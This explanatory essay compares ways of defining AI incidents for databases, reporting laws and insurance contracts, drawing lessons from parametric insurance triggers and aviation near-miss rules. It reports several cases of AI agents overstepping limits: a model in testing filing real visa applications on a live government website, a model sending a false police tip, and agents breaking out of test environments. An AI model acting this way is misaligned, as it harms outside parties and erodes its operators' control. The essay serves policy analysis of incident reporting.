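# Defining AI incidents for databases, reporting laws and contracts

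## What a definition of an AI incident has to do

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system leads to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or a late intervention. The wording matters because database editors use a definition to choose which failures to record, governments use one to specify which failures a company must report, and insurers and other contracting parties use one to determine when someone owes money or has to act.

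The term "AI incident" is recent. McGregor (2026) recalls in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, began in 2018 as a spreadsheet of cases with no agreed name. "Incidents" was left after other terms were ruled out. "Accidents" and "malfunctions" excluded deliberate harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" did not describe events, and "recalls" and "crashes" were too specific. Perset and Aranda (2024) still called it an "emerging term" in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

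Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot whether she can claim a discounted fare after her trip. The chatbot says yes, although the airline's policy doesn't allow it, so she buys a full-price ticket and loses $600. This type of failure is familiar. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots that fill gaps with made-up answers that sound like policy, and courts, regulators and insurers that make the business pay. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) addresses whether a company is legally responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer. Whether the event counts as an AI incident is a separate question, and the answer depends on who needs to know about it.

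A database editor would probably record it, because an extra record takes little work and a failure that looks trivial alone may turn out to be part of a pattern. The editor wants broad coverage so that others can learn from such patterns, and can accept an allegation without proof of fault.

A regulator would probably not count a wrong chatbot answer as an incident. Reporting to a regulator is a legal duty, and companies can comply only if they can tell which events it covers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates information sharing, a continuous exchange for collective learning, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated government body about a qualifying event. If every wrong chatbot answer qualified, companies would file thousands of reports and officials would have to read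 them. Still, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that some researchers want companies to report every incident, because harms that look insignificant in isolation can be severe in aggregate.

An insurer and its policyholder gain from opposite readings of a definition. If the airline's policy covers losses from "misleading AI outputs", the airline and its insurer can argue about what "misleading" means and whether the customer should have checked. Both are better off with wording that depends on facts a third party can verify, such as a tribunal's order or the amount of a refund.

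### The OECD's definitions and reporting framework

The OECD's 2024 definitions are the closest thing the field has to a shared vocabulary. Perset and Aranda built them on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. They define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of at least one of these four classes:

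- injury or harm to people's health, including psychological harm;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes the financial and electoral systems;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights (harm to an individual's reputation belongs here);
- harm to property, communities or the environment, where "property" extends to financial loss and to an organisation's reputation.

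The airline customer's $600 is a financial loss, and the OECD's definition sets no minimum, so the chatbot's answer counts as an AI incident. The definition also covers harm from misuse or from a use that the developer never intended.

A serious AI incident requires a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD left each jurisdiction to decide how much harm is serious. An AI disaster, the most severe category, is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

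An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and the term includes near misses. If an airline employee corrects the chatbot's answer before the customer buys her ticket, the OECD calls the event a hazard because no harm has followed.

In 2025 the OECD added a form for describing such events. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 criteria from 88 candidates drawn from four sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, an OECD portal on product recalls, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which finds cases in the news. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 filled gaps. The criteria fall into eight dimensions, from basic metadata and details of the harm to the AI model and the task it was performing.

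Only seven criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the relation between the AI system and the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, and the names of the system and its developer are optional. That makes sense for a public monitor that plans to accept reports from anyone, including people who do not know which company's model they were using. An authority enforcing a reporting deadline could do little with an undated report about an unnamed system. The framework sets no deadline itself, but it allows such an authority to make more of the criteria mandatory.

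The OECD has since asked the international standards bodies ISO and IEC to turn the framework into a standard. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of slides by the project's editor, Garris, for a May 2026 workshop, describes a working draft with 36 data elements. The draft expressly leaves open who should report an incident, when and to whom. It also defines incidents more broadly than the OECD does, covering any event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses. The draft therefore counts the chatbot answer that an employee caught in time as an incident, while the OECD calls it a hazard.

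Legislators have mostly avoided the general term. Sidhu and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act attaches its reporting duty to a "serious incident", while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced AI models, use "critical safety incident". None of the three laws defines "incident" by itself, even though the EU's definition of a serious incident begins with the words "an incident or malfunctioning". US federal guidance of October 2026 is similarly specific. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), it defines a "super intelligence control incident" ("super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI) as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. It defines a control near miss separately. Drafters can learn from this to be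 specific about the type of incident, as McGregor advised a workshop of US officials and companies.

### Target harm, indicator and trigger

Even a specific term can be hard to apply, because harm is often difficult to observe. A working definition therefore tends to have three parts. The target harm is the harm the definition is meant to cover. An indicator is something observable that stands in for that harm. A trigger is the stated condition on one or more indicators that, when met, leads to a record, a report or a payment.

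Suppose the airline wants its chatbot supplier to pay a fixed sum if the chatbot misleads customers on a large scale. The target harm is customers losing money because they relied on false answers. Nobody can count those customers, since some never learn that the answer was false. So the airline and the supplier agree to use the number of complaints about chatbot answers that the airline investigates and upholds as an indicator. They set the trigger at 50 such complaints within 30 days. When the fiftieth complaint in that period enters the log, the supplier owes the money, and neither side has to prove what customers lost. Parametric insurance likewise pays a pre-agreed sum when an indicator meets a trigger, whatever the actual loss.

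The indicator's trigger can fail to fire when the target harm occurs (a missed event) or fire without that harm (a false trigger). Insurers call the risk of such mismatches basis risk.

| | Many customers lost money through false chatbot answers | Few or none did |
|---|---|---|
| **50 or more upheld complaints in 30 days** | Correct payment | False trigger: staff logged complaints about a website error as chatbot complaints, and the supplier pays for a harm its product did not cause |
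| **Fewer than 50** | Missed event: hundreds of customers lost money, most never complained, and the supplier pays nothing | Correct non-payment |

Lowering the threshold from 50 complaints to 10 would catch more real failures but also produce more false alarms. A better indicator can reduce both missed failures and false alarms, though it usually costs more. For example, the airline could pay an outside auditor to check a random sample of chats against its written policies every month. This would also remove a conflict of interest in the original arrangement, where the airline decides which complaints to uphold and gets paid when it upholds enough of them.

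Automated monitoring has gaps as an indicator of AI failures, even though software can watch a system all day. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. A trigger that relied only on automated alerts would have missed those cases or caught them late.

Nobody can identify either error without first stating which harm the definition is meant to capture. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that no AI "breakout", in which an agent leaves its test environment and intrudes on outside systems, has clearly met the definition in California's law or the nearly identical ones in New York and Illinois. Excluding breakouts is correct if legislators wanted to hear about deaths and catastrophes, but if they wanted early warning that developers were losing control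 of their models, the definitions miss every one of those events.

### Five choices in every definition

A drafter has to make five choices, and whoever applies the definition later will have to make any that it leaves out.

1. **Harm or near miss.** The drafter has to decide whether harm must already have happened. Hoefer recounts how an Anthropic model, during testing, could not load a practice copy of a US government form, found the real one on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had stayed secure. With no harm done, the episode is at most a hazard in the OECD's terms. It looks much more like an incident under the federal guidance, which counts a loss of control whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer.

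2. **The link to the AI.** Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* (2026) reports on a worker for whom faulty AI guidance turned a hopeless case into a costly one. The advice was bad, but a person chose to act on it. The OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly" is wide enough for that loss, and a contract that covers only harm "caused by" an AI system may not be. There is also the matter of which side of the event the AI is on. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, propose separate categories for attacks on AI systems and for harm that results from an AI system's misuse or malfunction.

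3. **Severity.** With no minimum, a $600 loss is an incident. With a high one, many real harms disappear from view. Between these lie graded scales such as MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates each case in the AI Incident Database on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in 13 categories of harm.

4. **The unit of counting.** Suppose the chatbot gives the same false answer to 400 customers, each of whom loses $600, and the airline compensates them all. Its insurance has a deductible of $1,000 per incident, the part of each loss that the airline bears itself. If each customer is a separate incident, every loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If the faulty answer is one incident, the loss is $240,000 and the insurer pays $239,000. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. Some harms resist counting by incident altogether: MIT's scale rates individual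 events, so it does not capture harms that build up over many of them, such as the displacement of workers.

5. **The reporting clock.** A deadline needs a length and a starting moment, and the starting moment can matter more. In another of the cases that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A 15-day clock that started with the tip itself would have run out by mid-August, weeks before anyone at the company knew there was something to report. Had the clock started at detection, the company would probably have been on time.

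## How parametric insurance sets triggers and measures their misses

Parametric insurers have faced most of these choices since the 1990s. According to Actuarial Review's *Indexing the Future*, that is when utilities began to buy cover against unusually warm winters and cool summers. The market took in an estimated $16.2 billion in premiums in 2024, and its failures are quantified, which is rarely true of failures in AI incident definitions.

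### Paying on a measurement instead of a loss

Indemnity insurance pays for a loss based on an assessment made after the event. If a storm tears the roof off a shop, the owner files a claim, an adjuster inspects the damage, and the insurer pays for repairs up to the policy's limit. A parametric policy for the same shop might pay $50,000, without an inspection, whenever the wind at the nearest weather station passes 150 km/h. The owner collects the $50,000 even if the roof holds, and gets nothing if a weaker gust tears it off.

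Parametric insurance is attractive because it pays quickly and costs little. In *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, Clarke (2011) explains why indemnity cover for crops in poor countries proved unsustainably expensive. Assessing losses on many small farms costs a lot, insured farmers have less reason to look after their crops, and the farmers most likely to lose a harvest are the keenest to buy. A contract that pays based on rainfall avoids these problems because farmers can't affect how much it rains.

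In exchange, the buyer gives up cover for the loss itself. Clarke notes that international accounting standards treat a contract as insurance only if harm to the policyholder is a condition of payment. Under that rule, a contract that pays on rainfall alone is a derivative, like an oil future. Some contracts fall between the two. *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* (Maier and Scherer, 2025) points out that regulators may require policyholders to show that they suffered some loss before they collect.

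### Building a trigger

In 2024, the World Bank issued a $150 million catastrophe bond to protect Jamaica's government against hurricanes. The bond shows how the parts of a trigger work together. Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money at the start and earn a high return on it. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money, and the protected party receives what they lose.

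The designers' first step was to choose an indicator, and they used a storm's path and its central pressure, which falls as a hurricane intensifies. Both are closely related to the damage a storm causes, but neither measures it.

Next they needed a data source that neither side controls. The bond relies on readings from the US National Hurricane Center, which gains nothing whether or not the bond pays out. They also had to choose between getting data quickly and waiting for it to be reviewed. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* explains that some older bonds used a storm track that meteorologists reanalysed and sometimes revised, which could take weeks. Jamaica's bond uses the track file that is available almost at once.

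The threshold determines how often the bond pays. According to Artemis, the initial estimate was a 2.34% chance of a payout in any year, or about once in 42 years. Easier thresholds would have made payouts more frequent, and investors would have wanted a higher return for the extra risk.

A payout schedule then turns the measurement into a sum. Jamaica's starts at 30% of the bond and rises in a straight line to 100% as the pressure falls. Because of the 30% minimum, a slight difference in pressure at the threshold changes the payout from nothing to $45 million. A schedule that started near zero would make small measurement errors less costly, but would pay very little for a storm that only just qualified.

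Finally, an independent calculation agent applies the agreed formula to the agreed data and declares the result. AIR Worldwide was the agent for the 2024 bond, as the World Bank (2025) reported when the bond paid out.

*World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible CAT Bond Trigger Conditions* (Ahmed and Rambarran, 2024) cites a checklist from the Centre for Disaster Protection, under which a good trigger is reliable, timely, resistant to manipulation, cost-effective, legitimate and mutually agreed. These qualities can conflict. The paper contrasts "hard" triggers, such as a pressure reading, with "soft" ones that rest on judgement, such as the declaration of a state of emergency. A soft trigger can respond to damage that no instrument picked up, but it is easier to manipulate, since the government that declares the emergency may also receive the payout.

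### From one gauge to a model

The simplest trigger uses a single measurement that everyone can understand and check, such as the rainfall at one weather station. It fails when conditions at the gauge differ from those where the loss occurs, and an average can fail for the same reason. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid, describes an early drought contract in Malawi that used a national average. The contract never paid out in its four years, despite droughts, because rain elsewhere in the country always offset the dry areas. A chatbot's average error rate could likewise hide harm to one group of customers.

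A location box ties the measurement to a place. Jamaica's bond divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold, and pays when a storm's track crosses a box while the storm's pressure is at or below that box's threshold. In 1999, the owner of Tokyo Disneyland bought earthquake protection through a bond that required a stronger earthquake for a payout the farther the epicentre was from the park. Both designs account for the fact that a moderate event nearby can do as much damage as a severe one far away. The wildfire insurer Kettle uses a smaller box, the customer's property, and pays when the mapped outline of a fire crosses into it, Actuarial Review reports. That works well because a fire that reaches a building often destroys it.

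A modelled-loss trigger feeds measurements into a computer model that estimates the damage, and the estimate determines the payment. Demex, which sells storm cover to insurers, fits its model to each client's past claims. The estimate can be much closer to the target harm than a raw measurement, but the parties have to trust every assumption in the model, and few of them can check it.

A double trigger combines two conditions. The insurer Arbol, for example, sells cover based on both rainfall and temperature. Requiring both conditions makes false triggers rarer but missed events more common, while requiring only one of them has the opposite effect. The second condition can also be an inspection, in which case the insurer uses a cheap satellite reading to decide where to send people to check the fields.

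### Measuring the gap

The basic measure of a trigger's error is the loss minus the payout. If a shop loses $80,000 and the policy pays $50,000, the gap is $30,000. If it loses nothing and still collects $50,000, the gap is minus $50,000. (Insurers name the errors from the payout's side, so a positive gap is "negative" basis risk.)

Insurers assess a trigger over many years because a single gap between payout and loss is little evidence of how well it works. Suppose a region has losses in 10 years out of a century. The trigger fires in 10 years, but only 6 of those are loss years. The miss rate is the share of loss years with no payout, which is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The false-trigger rate is the share of years without losses that had a payout, which is 4 out of 90, or about 4%.

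Other summaries of the same record make the trigger look far better. It was right in 92 years out of 100, but a policy that never paid would have been right in 90. If every loss and every payout were $60,000, the average gap between payout and loss over the century would be zero, because the four overpayments cancel the four missed losses. The false-trigger rate can mislead too. It is only 4%, yet 4 of the 10 payouts went to years without a loss, because those years are much more common. The same arithmetic applies to any rare harm, including most serious AI incidents.

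Few insurers publish such figures. Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo (2016), in *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection*, found usable data for an Indian scheme that insured 9 million farmers using a rainfall index. They compared payments with harvests for 270 local versions of the product over nine years, 2,430 cases in all. They called a harvest bad if it was at most 30% of the local average, and a payment significant if it exceeded the premium.

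| | Bad harvest | Better harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant payment** | 73 | 801 |
| **No payment, or an insignificant one** | 75 | 1,481 |

The scheme missed 75 of 148 bad harvests, a miss rate of 51%. It made a significant payment in 801 of the 2,282 other cases, or 35%. The 35% overstates the error somewhat, since a farmer who harvested 40% of the usual crop had suffered a real loss but was still counted among the other cases. The miss rate dropped to 33% when Morsink and colleagues counted any payment, however small, and estimated the odds statistically.

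They also found that in catastrophic years farmers received on average $1.01 for every dollar of premium, barely more than they had paid. Even these figures may overstate how well the policy worked, because they use local average harvests, which don't show when some farmers lost everything while their neighbours did well.

Counting a trigger's misses requires first deciding what it was supposed to catch. Morsink and colleagues illustrate this with an invented Ghanaian farmer, Angela, who buys drought insurance for 100 Ghanaian cedis and borrows money for better seed and fertiliser. Locusts damage her maize and then a flood destroys it. The policy pays nothing because there was no drought, so she has lost her crop and her premium and still owes the loan. This is not a miss under the contract, but it is a bad one given that governments and donors support such insurance to protect poor farmers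 from ruin. Similarly, an AI incident law can define loss of control over a model exactly and still miss most of the deaths that the public expected it to cover.

### When a missed event is worse than no cover

Angela would have been better off without the policy. Clarke turned that observation into a theory of who should buy parametric cover. In his model, a person may or may not suffer a loss and an index may or may not trigger a payout, which gives four possible outcomes.

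We can apply this model to the century in the earlier example. A business owner has $100,000 and loses $60,000 in a bad year. She can buy a policy that pays $60,000 when the trigger fires. The trigger fires once in ten years on average, so a premium of $6,000 a year would just cover the payouts. The insurer charges one and a half times that, or $9,000.

| Outcome | Years in 100 | Wealth without cover | Wealth with cover |
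|---|---|---|---|
| No loss, no payout | 86 | $100,000 | $91,000 |
| No loss, payout (false trigger) | 4 | $100,000 | $151,000 |
| Loss, payout | 6 | $40,000 | $91,000 |
| Loss, no payout (missed event) | 4 | $40,000 | $31,000 |

With cover, the worst outcome drops from $40,000 to $31,000. Indemnity insurance doesn't lower a buyer's worst outcome as long as it pays valid claims. Because parametric cover can, Clarke finds that an extremely cautious person, who cares only about the worst that can happen, shouldn't buy it at any price above zero. Someone indifferent to risk shouldn't buy it either when the premium exceeds the average payout, as it does here. At such prices, only people between these extremes have a reason to buy, and their demand first rises with caution and then falls. At a break-even price of $6,000, every cautious buyer short of the extreme should take some cover, but never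 the full amount.

Clarke also shows when nobody who dislikes risk should buy. Let *p* be the chance of a loss, *q* the chance that the trigger fires, *r* the chance of a loss with no payout, and *m* the premium as a multiple of the average payout. Cover is worth considering only if it leaves people better off on average in the years when they suffer a loss, which requires

(*p* − *r*) / *p* > *q* × *m*.

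The left side is the share of losses that bring a payout, and the right side is the premium as a fraction of the sum covered. For the business owner, *p* and *q* are both 10% and *r* is 4%, so the left side is 0.6 and the condition fails once the premium reaches six times the average payout. Real products can fail it at much lower premiums. Clarke used rainfall and harvest records for maize farmers in an unnamed developing country and found that no risk-averse farmer should buy the cover if the premium is more than 1.75 times the average payout. Every unsubsidised Indian policy for which he had a price cost at least 1.75 times its average payout.

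Clarke's theory could explain why only 5–10% of households bought rainfall cover in trials in two Indian states, although most named rainfall as their greatest risk, and why the most cautious bought least. Other economists had blamed distrust, poor understanding or lack of cash. The theory doesn't rule those out, but it shows that farmers could have fully understood the product and still refused it.

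Clarke proposes that the insurer refund the premium after a missed event. The business owner's worst outcome would then return to $40,000, and even the most cautious buyer would want full cover. The refund would cost about $360 a year on average, since the insurer would owe $9,000 in 4 years out of 100. But someone would have to confirm that a loss had happened, which brings back part of the expense that parametric insurance was meant to avoid. Clarke suggests leaving that to local groups who already know whose crop failed.

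In more recent research, Maier and Scherer calculate how large the payout should be once the trigger fires. They weight shortfalls and overpayments separately, and square the errors so that large ones count for more. The best fixed payout is then an "expectile" of the losses when the trigger fires, a kind of average that can lean towards the high or the low end. The business owner's trigger fires ten times in a century, six times with a loss of $60,000 and four times with none. If shortfalls and overpayments matter equally, the best payout is the ordinary average, $36,000. If shortfalls get twice the weight of overpayments, it rises to about $51,400, because Maier and Scherer's formula also squares the weights.

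Changing the payout does not help in the four years when the trigger fails to fire. A drafter who is worried about missed events has to change the indicator or the threshold, because a larger payment or a stricter duty applies only after the trigger fires. Maier and Scherer's survey of earlier research includes a measure that suits such decisions. The designer assigns a loss to each of the four outcomes, weights each loss by how often the outcome occurs, and adds them up. For a reporting law, a missed warning of a dangerous failure might do a thousand times as much harm as an unnecessary report, so a trigger with many false alarms could still be the better choice.

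### Malawi's drought cover, 2015–16

African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, sells governments drought insurance with a modelled-loss trigger. Its software uses satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a reference crop received enough water. If the crop did not, the software estimates how many people the shortfall affected and what it would cost to help them.

For the 2015–16 season, Malawi paid $4.7 million for a policy. According to Reeves, it would pay up to $30 million if the insurer's model showed more than 1.39 million people affected, with a response cost above $58.58 million. A severe drought followed, and in April 2016 the president declared a state of emergency. In May, a government assessment done with help from UN agencies found that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The insurer's model put the number affected at 20,594, so the policy paid nothing.

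African Risk Capacity (2016) found that the satellite rainfall data were in line with Malawi's own gauges, but the model made a wrong assumption about maize. It assumed varieties that take 120 to 140 days to mature, while many farmers had switched to a 90-day type. Slow-growing maize can recover from a dry spell if rain comes late. The faster type could not, and the season's rainfall pattern suited it badly. Correcting the crop assumption raised the model's figure to about 2 million people, and the insurer issued an amended policy and announced a payout of about $8.1 million in November.

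The money arrived in January 2017. Malawi's plan had counted on a payment in May, so that food distribution could begin by August. By then the government had put the cost of its response at $395 million.

Even the corrected figure was less than a third of the official one. The official assessment counted everyone who would be short of food, whatever the cause, while the model counted only people affected by that season's drought, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. Reeves argues that the model should have allowed for the previous year's poor harvest and for rising maize prices, both of which made people more vulnerable. African Risk Capacity considered the corrected result a reasonable picture of actual conditions and defended the model as robust.

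Accounts also differ on how the payment came about. Actuarial Review calls it "negotiated". African Risk Capacity told Reeves that there was no negotiation, only a correction to the reference crop. But it confirmed that it had no set procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay.

The missing procedure was a serious design fault because officials had to improvise while people went hungry. Malawi did not renew its policy for the following season.

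### Jamaica's bond and two hurricanes

Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024, causing about $200 million in damage and losses, or 1.1% of the country's GDP (Musselwhite, *Jamaica's DRF strategy effectively managed Beryl losses*, 2025). The government declared the whole island a disaster area, but Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing (Fortune, *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond*, 2024).

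According to Artemis' early, unofficial analysis, Beryl's central pressure was 959 millibars as it brushed the coast and then rose to 965 as the storm weakened. Its track crossed two of the bond's boxes, which required 950 and 940 millibars or less, so the pressure was too high to trigger a payment in either. The next closest box had a threshold of 960, so a slightly different path could have brought a payment. The Jamaican Ministry of Finance's *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments* said that Beryl would certainly have triggered the bond if it had made landfall or kept its intensity from earlier that week.

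Ahmed and Rambarran saw the lack of a payout after Beryl as a failure, arguing that the bond's rigid conditions had protected investors at Jamaica's expense. They called for broader triggers that combine measurements with judgement. Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection disagreed. In Artemis' *Jamaica's disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*, he pointed out that the bond's designers meant it for losses expected about once in 42 years, while Beryl was only the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years. He acknowledged that 25 years is too short a record for a precise estimate.

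Meenan's argument is stronger, because the bond was only one layer of Jamaica's protection. A regional insurance pool with lower thresholds paid about $26.6 million after Beryl, and the government could also have drawn on a $207 million line of credit. The finance ministry had said it did not expect every storm to trigger every instrument. If the bond had been Jamaica's only cover, the lack of a payout would have been a costly miss.

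Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, and this time the bond paid in full. The calculation agent confirmed the $150 million payout nine days after landfall, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), and Jamaica had the money by December. In May 2026 the World Bank issued a $200 million replacement with an estimated 3.86% chance of a payout each year, or about once in 26 years. The new trigger looks more sensitive, but a different firm modelled the risk, so the probability may not be strictly comparable with the earlier bond's.

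### Indemnity insurance has gaps too

Defenders of parametric cover reply that indemnity insurance doesn't match losses perfectly either. An article in Insurance Journal lists deductibles, exclusions, caps on some types of loss and poor claims handling among the reasons a payment may fall short of what the customer expected. The article promotes parametric products, but its point is fair. Actuarial Review describes two families who fled the same Colorado wildfire, one of which got prompt help from its insurer while the other faced months of paperwork and uncertainty. During the pandemic, many businesses lost their income without any physical damage and found that their policies covered lost income only when there was such damage.

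Clarke's theory supports the comparison because his equations treat an exclusion or an insolvent insurer the same way as an index that fails to trigger a payout. In each case, the customer has paid a premium, suffered a loss and received nothing. He adds that nonpayment for the first two reasons should be uncommon where regulators supervise insurers well, whereas a weather index may miss a large share of losses even when everyone behaves properly.

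After a miss, a customer with an indemnity policy can dispute the decision with evidence of the loss. Under a parametric policy, such evidence is usually irrelevant, and the customer has to show that someone misread the data or misapplied the formula. Wording such as "serious harm" in an AI contract makes the first kind of dispute more likely. Using a count of upheld complaints instead avoids many of these disputes, but the count will fail to match the harm more often.

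### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Parametric insurers mostly avoid distorted indicators by choosing ones that neither party can influence. Jamaica's government cannot affect a hurricane's pressure, and the forecasters who measure it have no stake in the bond. With AI, the company that must report or pay for an incident may hold the only logs of what its system did. It may also decide what to log, how long to keep the logs and which complaints to uphold. These choices can distort an indicator even when the company is honest. For example, a company that cuts its logging to save money will detect fewer incidents, so its record will look better.

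AI loss histories are also short. Even the invented 100-year weather record contains only ten loss years, so its miss rate of 4 in 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Morsink and colleagues warn that a policy that pays once a decade needs decades of results before anyone can judge it. The AI Incident Database has existed for less than a decade and contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported. Nobody knows how many others there were, so the true miss rate can't be calculated from the database alone.

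Malawi's trigger failed because farmers had changed the maize they grew and the model hadn't been updated. Triggers for AI incidents could become outdated faster, because developers replace AI systems far more often than farmers replace crops. Suppose an airline updates its chatbot, and the new version makes fewer mistakes but words them more convincingly. Complaints could fall while customers lose more money, and a threshold of 50 complaints that worked well before the update would miss the harm.

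Morsink and colleagues suggest pooling results from many similar products to partly make up for short records. AI companies could likewise combine records from many businesses that use chatbots for the same task. But if most of those businesses run the same underlying model, one faulty update could affect them all at once, so pooling would help less than if their chatbots failed independently.

Designers can also test a trigger against events that haven't happened yet. In *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, the actuary Xuan You recommends running it through a range of plausible scenarios to show buyers where the payout would differ from the loss, and checking the data sources and verification process. Columbia SIPA (2026) argues in a report on farm insurance that performance in bad years should be a basic screening question before launch. Similarly, before a company or regulator relies on an AI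 incident definition, its drafters should list the failures it most needs to catch and check whether it would catch them.

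## Deciding whether harm must already have happened

Any definition of an AI incident would cover a self-driving car that runs a stop sign and hits a cyclist. In *AI Incidents*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2025) use the same mistake at an empty junction, where no one is hurt, as their example of a near miss. They argue that companies should have to report near misses as well as actual harm. A definition can also include hazards, the unsafe conditions that exist before anything goes wrong.

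### Three options and their wording

A harm-only definition might read "an event in which the operation of an AI system led to death, injury or financial loss". It produces relatively few reports, and an outsider can check most of them against a hospital record or a bank statement. The EU's AI Act mostly takes this approach. But the duty to report then depends partly on luck. A self-driving car could run ten stop signs at empty junctions, and its maker would not have to report anything until the car injured somebody.

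Companies also can't always see the harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) consider a developer whose model helps someone with a biological weapon, or whose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are stolen. The developer may notice the help or the theft in its own records, but any harm that follows happens outside its systems. If the duty to report begins only once harm is confirmed, the developer may report too late or not at all.

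To add near misses, a drafter could extend the sentence with "or could have led to such harm, but did not because of chance or an intervention". This is close to Dixon and Frase's wording. The addition would cover the empty junction, but it would also lead to many more reports and some arguments about what "could have" happened.

To cover hazards, the drafter would add "any condition that could plausibly lead to such harm". For example, engineers might find that the car's software misses stop signs partly covered by leaves. Reporting this would give the earliest possible warning, but developers know of many weaknesses in their systems, and most of these never hurt anyone. Dixon and Frase would leave hazards to voluntary reporting because a duty to report them could overwhelm the reporting system. They therefore separate near misses from hazards, which the OECD groups together. Wei and Heim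 (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that outside experts may be the only people who can discover some hazards, so reports of those hazards may need their own channel.

A few dangers justify a mandatory report before any harm is confirmed. The World Health Organization's rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would treat three AI events the same way: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. They justify such triggers by three conditions that all apply together: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences.

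### How aviation separates accidents from near misses

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation defines the terms that air accident investigators use worldwide. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's air accident bureau (BAAI), defines an accident as an occurrence in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft sustains certain kinds of damage, between the time anyone boards to fly and the time everyone has left. An incident, according to CAA Sri Lanka's *Aircraft Accident and Incidents*, is any other occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operation". A serious incident is one whose circumstances show that an accident was highly probable.

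Aviation uses "incident" almost the opposite way from the OECD, which matters for drafters who borrow these terms. In aviation, an event that causes serious harm is called an accident, and "incident" covers the rest, including near misses.

Investigators have a method for judging "high probability", which could otherwise be as hard to apply as "could have". AAIA, Hong Kong's air accident investigation authority, first considers the most credible way the event could have got worse, and whether that would have been an accident. It then looks only at the defences that worked or were still in place, such as alarms, crew training and backup systems. It considers them effective if several would have had to fail together for the accident to happen, and limited if few or none were left or only luck prevented it.

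| | Effective defences remained | Limited defences remained |
|---|---|---|
| **An accident was credible** | Incident | Serious incident |
| **No accident was credible** | Incident | Incident |

AAIA pairs the test with a list of examples, including take-offs from a taxiway, cockpit fires that the crew put out, and fuel shortages that force a pilot to declare an emergency. The list helps people recognise a serious incident quickly, but the test takes priority, so an event on the list may not qualify if effective defences remained.

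The definitions still miss some dangerous events. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, lists several, including a July 2013 fire at Heathrow on a parked, empty aircraft, which fell outside the definitions because nobody had boarded it to fly. An AI law that covers only released products would have a similar gap, since several of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 happened during testing. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that reporting duties also cover training, evaluation and a developer's internal use of its models.

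### Aviation's confidential channel

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the details on to pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

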